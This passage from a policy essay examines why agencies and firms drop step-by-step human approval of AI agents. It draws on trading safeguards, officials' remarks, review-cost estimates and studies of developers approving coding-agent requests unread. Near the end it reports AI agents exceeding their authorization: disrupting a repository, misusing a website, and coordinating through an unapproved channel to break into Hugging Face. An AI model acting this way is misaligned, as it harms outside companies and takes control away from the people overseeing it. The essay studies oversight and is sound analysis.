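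The rules that followed put limits on both sides of the order:

| Rule | When it started | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | Adopted in November 2010, in force from July 2011 | Brokers must have automatic checks that block orders above set credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors |
| Limit up-limit down | April 2013 | Trades in a share cannot take place outside a moving price band, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays stuck at the edge |
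| Revised market-wide halts | April 2013 | A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day |

Regulators introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987, but the fall in May 2010 was too small to trigger them. The revised halts stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Each halt lasted fifteen minutes, which gives people time to read the news and decide whether they still want to sell.

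None of these rules brought back approval of each order. The SEC required the broker to control the checks directly, so that a customer in a hurry could not switch them off. The wholesaler similarly has the bank refuse large transfers instead of just telling its agent not to make them. The regulators' stated concerns were investors and orderly markets. Trading therefore shows that a civilian industry can replace step-by-step approval with advance limits for its own commercial reasons, as the separate-causes explanation would predict.

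Automated trading can cause large losses quickly when it lacks automatic limits. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software installation caused Knight Capital, a large trading firm, to send millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions relied entirely on people to notice a problem, and the firm had no automatic check to stop its orders once they exceeded what it could afford.

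## Why civilian agencies, firms and users relax or keep human approval

Most civilian work doesn't involve racing a network intruder or a rival trader, but officials, companies and software developers still drop human approval, or say they want to. They mostly say there is too much to review and too few people left to review it, though some also doubt that the reviews do any good.

### What agency officials say

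In May 2026 Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several units of the Department of Transportation, said that in "transformative use cases" the human must "get out of the loop". Otherwise "your human will always be your limiting factor", he said, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. One of his units, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, handles about 500,000 inspections a year and believes they miss many fraudulent carriers. An AI agent could ask a carrier for its documents and take over other low-risk tasks.

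"Limiting factor" is very close to the military premise that human approval is the slowest step, but Saini did not use the rest of the military argument. Fraudulent carriers are opponents of a sort, but they gain by never being inspected, and they gain little when a person takes five minutes to approve a request for documents. Saini also argued that private firms were already handing work to AI, which is pressure to keep up with business rather than with a foreign army. He said that because government has to explain its decisions, an agency could hand over the "benign" ones and keep the rest.

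Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department IT program manager and security lead who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", gave a different reason in October 2026: "we just don't have the resources anymore", as Will reports. He would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a good risk management framework and monitored its networks continuously. The wholesaler has roughly the same arrangement for small invoices, with limits that the agent cannot change.

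Rojas, a civilian official who wanted less human approval, mentioned China and Russia as a reason for regulation, a conclusion Hegseth would probably dislike. Rojas wanted the country to agree on rules that would let people use AI safely and protect them against "bad actors", and he partly disagreed with giving AI companies free rein.

A queue looks the same whether more work arrived or half of the reviewers left. The cause matters for policy because the loss of reviewers starts with a budget decision, which the same government could reverse.

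Other officials disagreed with Saini and Rojas, some at the same events. Melody Bell, who was running an environmental management centre at the Department of Energy, said that "we'll never take the human being out of the equation". Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said that the agency would never replace humans, because its work is too complex. Both statements could still hold if an agency kept every caseworker but stopped asking them to approve what its AI agents do.

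Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, more directly favoured keeping humans in the loop. His agency works where national security and domestic government overlap, so military impatience with human approval might appear there among the first places. He thought the security threat from AI was real and drew a lesson about responsibility from it, comparing AI to a gun given to a child. FedScoop also found officials at Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the FBI hesitant about agents.

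Kevin Walsh, who leads the IT and cybersecurity team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, came closest to the military argument when he said that defenders need AI because attackers use it. But he was talking about using AI, not about letting it act alone, and he worried that the government lacks the oversight and expertise to tell when a system is wrong.

These are conference remarks, not agency policy, but they are still useful because officials on a panel tend to give the reason on their minds.

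### The cost of reviewing 500,000 inspections

FedScoop gives no review time, so assume that a person spends five minutes reviewing what the AI proposed for each of the 500,000 inspections. The reviews would take about 41,700 hours a year. A full-time employee works about 1,760 hours a year after holidays and leave, so the agency would need 24 people.

| Review time per inspection | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
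|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4,167 | 2.4 |
| 5 minutes | 41,667 | 23.7 |
| 20 minutes | 166,667 | 94.7 |

If we also assume that each of the 24 costs $120,000 a year, the reviews cost $2.9 million a year, or just under $6 per inspection. Whether that is worth paying depends on the action. If one proposal in fifty is wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, review pays for itself when an error costs more than about $576. An unnecessary request for documents costs a carrier much less than that, but wrongly taking a truck off the road for several days could easily cost more. This supports Saini's narrower proposal about benign decisions but gives little support to his broader one.

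With only 12 reviewers, about a thousand inspections would go unreviewed every working day because of the budget, not machine speed. Each review would still take five minutes, even though the reviewers would look like the limiting factor.

Saini's argument is stronger if agents let the agency do far more than it does now. An agency that wanted to check carriers ten times as often would need 237 reviewers if each check took five minutes to review, and it might never get them. Without them, it would have to choose between having a person approve every check and running the extra checks. Even so, the obstacle would be a shortage of money and staff.

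### How often users of coding agents give approval

The best figures on private use come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask for approval before running a command or changing a file, and their makers can count the answers. These tools have spread quickly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used AI agents, compared with 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

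Anthropic has published two sets of figures on its product Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how often people let the agent work without approving anything. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) has newer figures on how people answer the approval requests they see. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked people directly, in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026.

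| Data | Group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions | Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Code users with about 750 sessions | Sessions with full automatic approval | Over 40% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Code users | Permission requests that users approved | 97% |
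| Anthropic, August 2026 | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Sessions that began with permission checks switched off | 25% |
| Salerno and colleagues | 115 practitioners | Say they read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Salerno and colleagues | 115 practitioners | Say they approve by default | 20.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 developers | Often approve at least one type of action without close review | 64% |

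The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly careful developer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Better evidence is that users reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, though people may simply have more opinions about plans than about commands. Still, the difference might mean that the wholesaler's manager, who approves one list of payments each Friday, reviews it more carefully than a series of separate requests.

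People who stop approving an agent's actions do not necessarily stop paying attention. In the February data, users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The experienced users had moved from approving actions in advance ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). This may be sensible for a developer, who can often undo a bad edit that she notices a minute later. It would suit the wholesaler's clerk less well, because the bank may already have sent the money.

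Outside coding, the use of agents appears more cautious, though the evidence is less certain. Anthropic's researchers studied nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. They estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. However, Claude made these classifications, and "in some way" covers much more than approval in advance. Also, nearly half of the actions were software work.

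### Convenience, deadlines and habit

One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of working faster. Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said, "I'm not going to read anything." A third cared about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and people probably under-report this.

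The developer with three hours left and the commander in the military argument are both in a hurry, but the developer's deadline comes from a customer or a manager, who could move it.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to approve actions this way (61%, against 67% of the others). This is worrying because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

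The same people still want to decide some things themselves. In Wu's survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. More than half of those who said what would make them grant more autonomy asked for firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. In Salerno's survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative control of a machine. Neither sample represents developers in general, and people may approve things in practice that they say they would never approve.

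### Whether reviewers catch errors

The most serious argument against approval is that reviewers miss too much. Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

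If the hypothetical officer at the army depot caught only 13.6% of the errors, her minute of review would be worth about $27 instead of $100. Even on a quiet day, the delay would cost more than $27.

Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so adding a human check would have helped very little. But Anthropic sells the product, and the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. They also had no code to lose, and a developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully.

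Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry, who are more like the wholesaler's clerk. Her 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions and spent an average of about eight seconds on each of the 18.

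Part of that 40.3% is harmless. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind. Excluding the phone call, the figure falls to 32%. But about a third also let it read private messages or recent bank transactions it did not need.

Yan also tested pre-authorization by having another 35 participants first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant brought to them, so people seem to like being asked more than they like refusing. They received fewer requests than the group asked to approve every action, and they were less strict. Yan added some people to the pre-authorization group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

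Nicolas Spatola has studied how people come to rely on AI. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbot help that gave instructions, answers, or both. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, explains that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. His essay does not give the size of the effect. If the effect holds in offices, an agency that measures only how quickly its staff close cases will see an improvement for months before it sees the damage from missed errors.

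The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. A clerk reviewing payments would probably also catch fewer mistakes if "approve" took one click and "reject" opened a form.

Experts doing their own jobs may be better reviewers than these results suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. When studies of experts on realistic tasks did find a bias, it was much weaker.

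An experiment with future army officers supports the same conclusion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. After answering, participants saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. In rounds where they could check the answer themselves, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

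Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who do a task poorly are less able to judge when to overrule a machine. The cadets also knew more about AI, and the public was surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets took part.

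Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that as an AI system makes fewer mistakes, it costs more to keep people alert for the remaining ones. It recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. The wholesaler's clerk could apply that advice by skipping the regular bills and reading every invoice with a new bank account on it.

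### An automated reviewer becomes the default

In response to its own figures, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. It had introduced the mode as a preview on March 24, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Until then, the standard settings required users to approve every command and file change. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. Users can still choose to approve each action, but those who keep the default will no longer be asked about most of them.

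This is the clearest case of a company relaxing human approval for ordinary customers. Anthropic said users approved requests without reading them, disliked the interruptions, and got more done without them. Teams and businesses that used auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), though keener users may have been the first to try it. Anthropic did not mention military speed, and the timing makes defence influence unlikely, since the March preview came out two days before Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures against the company.

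In auto mode, the agent goes back to asking for human approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Other developers have kept approval as the default. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which scientists use AI agents to run large computations. The agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it needs permission to change files elsewhere or to submit a computation. The builders have not moved any class of action to full autonomy. Like the hospital's rule for laptops, their rule exempts small actions from approval when the effects stay in one place.

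The next table sorts the reasons people gave for relaxing approval and suggests what might reduce each pressure without giving up approval altogether.

| Reason | Clearest example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Military speed | None outside cyber defence, where Bill English's rules of engagement come closest | Advance limits on what the system may do |
| Workload | Saini's 500,000 inspections | Review only the actions that could do real harm |
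| Staffing | Rojas after the cuts at Agriculture | Hire reviewers, or give agents less to do |
| Cost | The 25% rise in pull requests at Anthropic's customers | Count the cost of errors as well as the output |
| Convenience | The developer who had to click every ten seconds | Approve a plan once instead of every step |
| Doubt that review works | The 13.6% catch rate | Plant test errors, and train or replace reviewers who miss them |

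The reasons overlap. A staff shortage leaves reviewers with too much work, so they review carelessly, and the careless reviews are then cited as a reason to drop review. An agency could go through all these stages in a year without anyone deciding that human judgment was worthless.

### The response to unauthorized actions in 2026

While these defaults were loosening, OpenAI's agents did several things that nobody had allowed. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026), a commentary by the founder of an investor-relations technology company, describes three incidents. During internal security tests in the spring, the agents disrupted a public software repository and misused a German website. In July, about 1,200 of them coordinated through an unapproved channel and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed that its agents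 were responsible for all three incidents.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter in response. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer told Congress that voluntary commitments were no longer enough, reversing the company's earlier position. Two senators put questions or demands to the company. South Korea's cybersecurity agency began rewriting its guidelines to cover autonomous agents. OWASP, which ranks software security risks, moved "excessive agency" (giving a system more freedom or access than its task needs) from sixth to third on its list for AI applications.

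Bolling lists no response in which anyone accepts the lack of permission in exchange for speed. But people expected the agents to stay within their assigned task, and they can expect that without approving every action. A developer who has switched off every approval request can still be furious when the agent breaks into another company. Her expectation is closer to pre-authorization, and it depends on limits that the agent cannot get around.

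The same issue then led OpenAI to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. It made the decision in September, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI lost time in a fierce commercial race, but it had other reasons to be careful because senators were already asking questions. The decision therefore does not show that it would always put authorization before speed.

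The White House responded on September 29, when Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) calls it an agreement to "self-police". The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump had complained about bureaucracy in NSPM-11 three months earlier, but he was now asking AI companies to let outsiders check them. An auditor examines the company, usually after the fact, so a company could have all three safeguards and still sell an agent that pays invoices without human approval.
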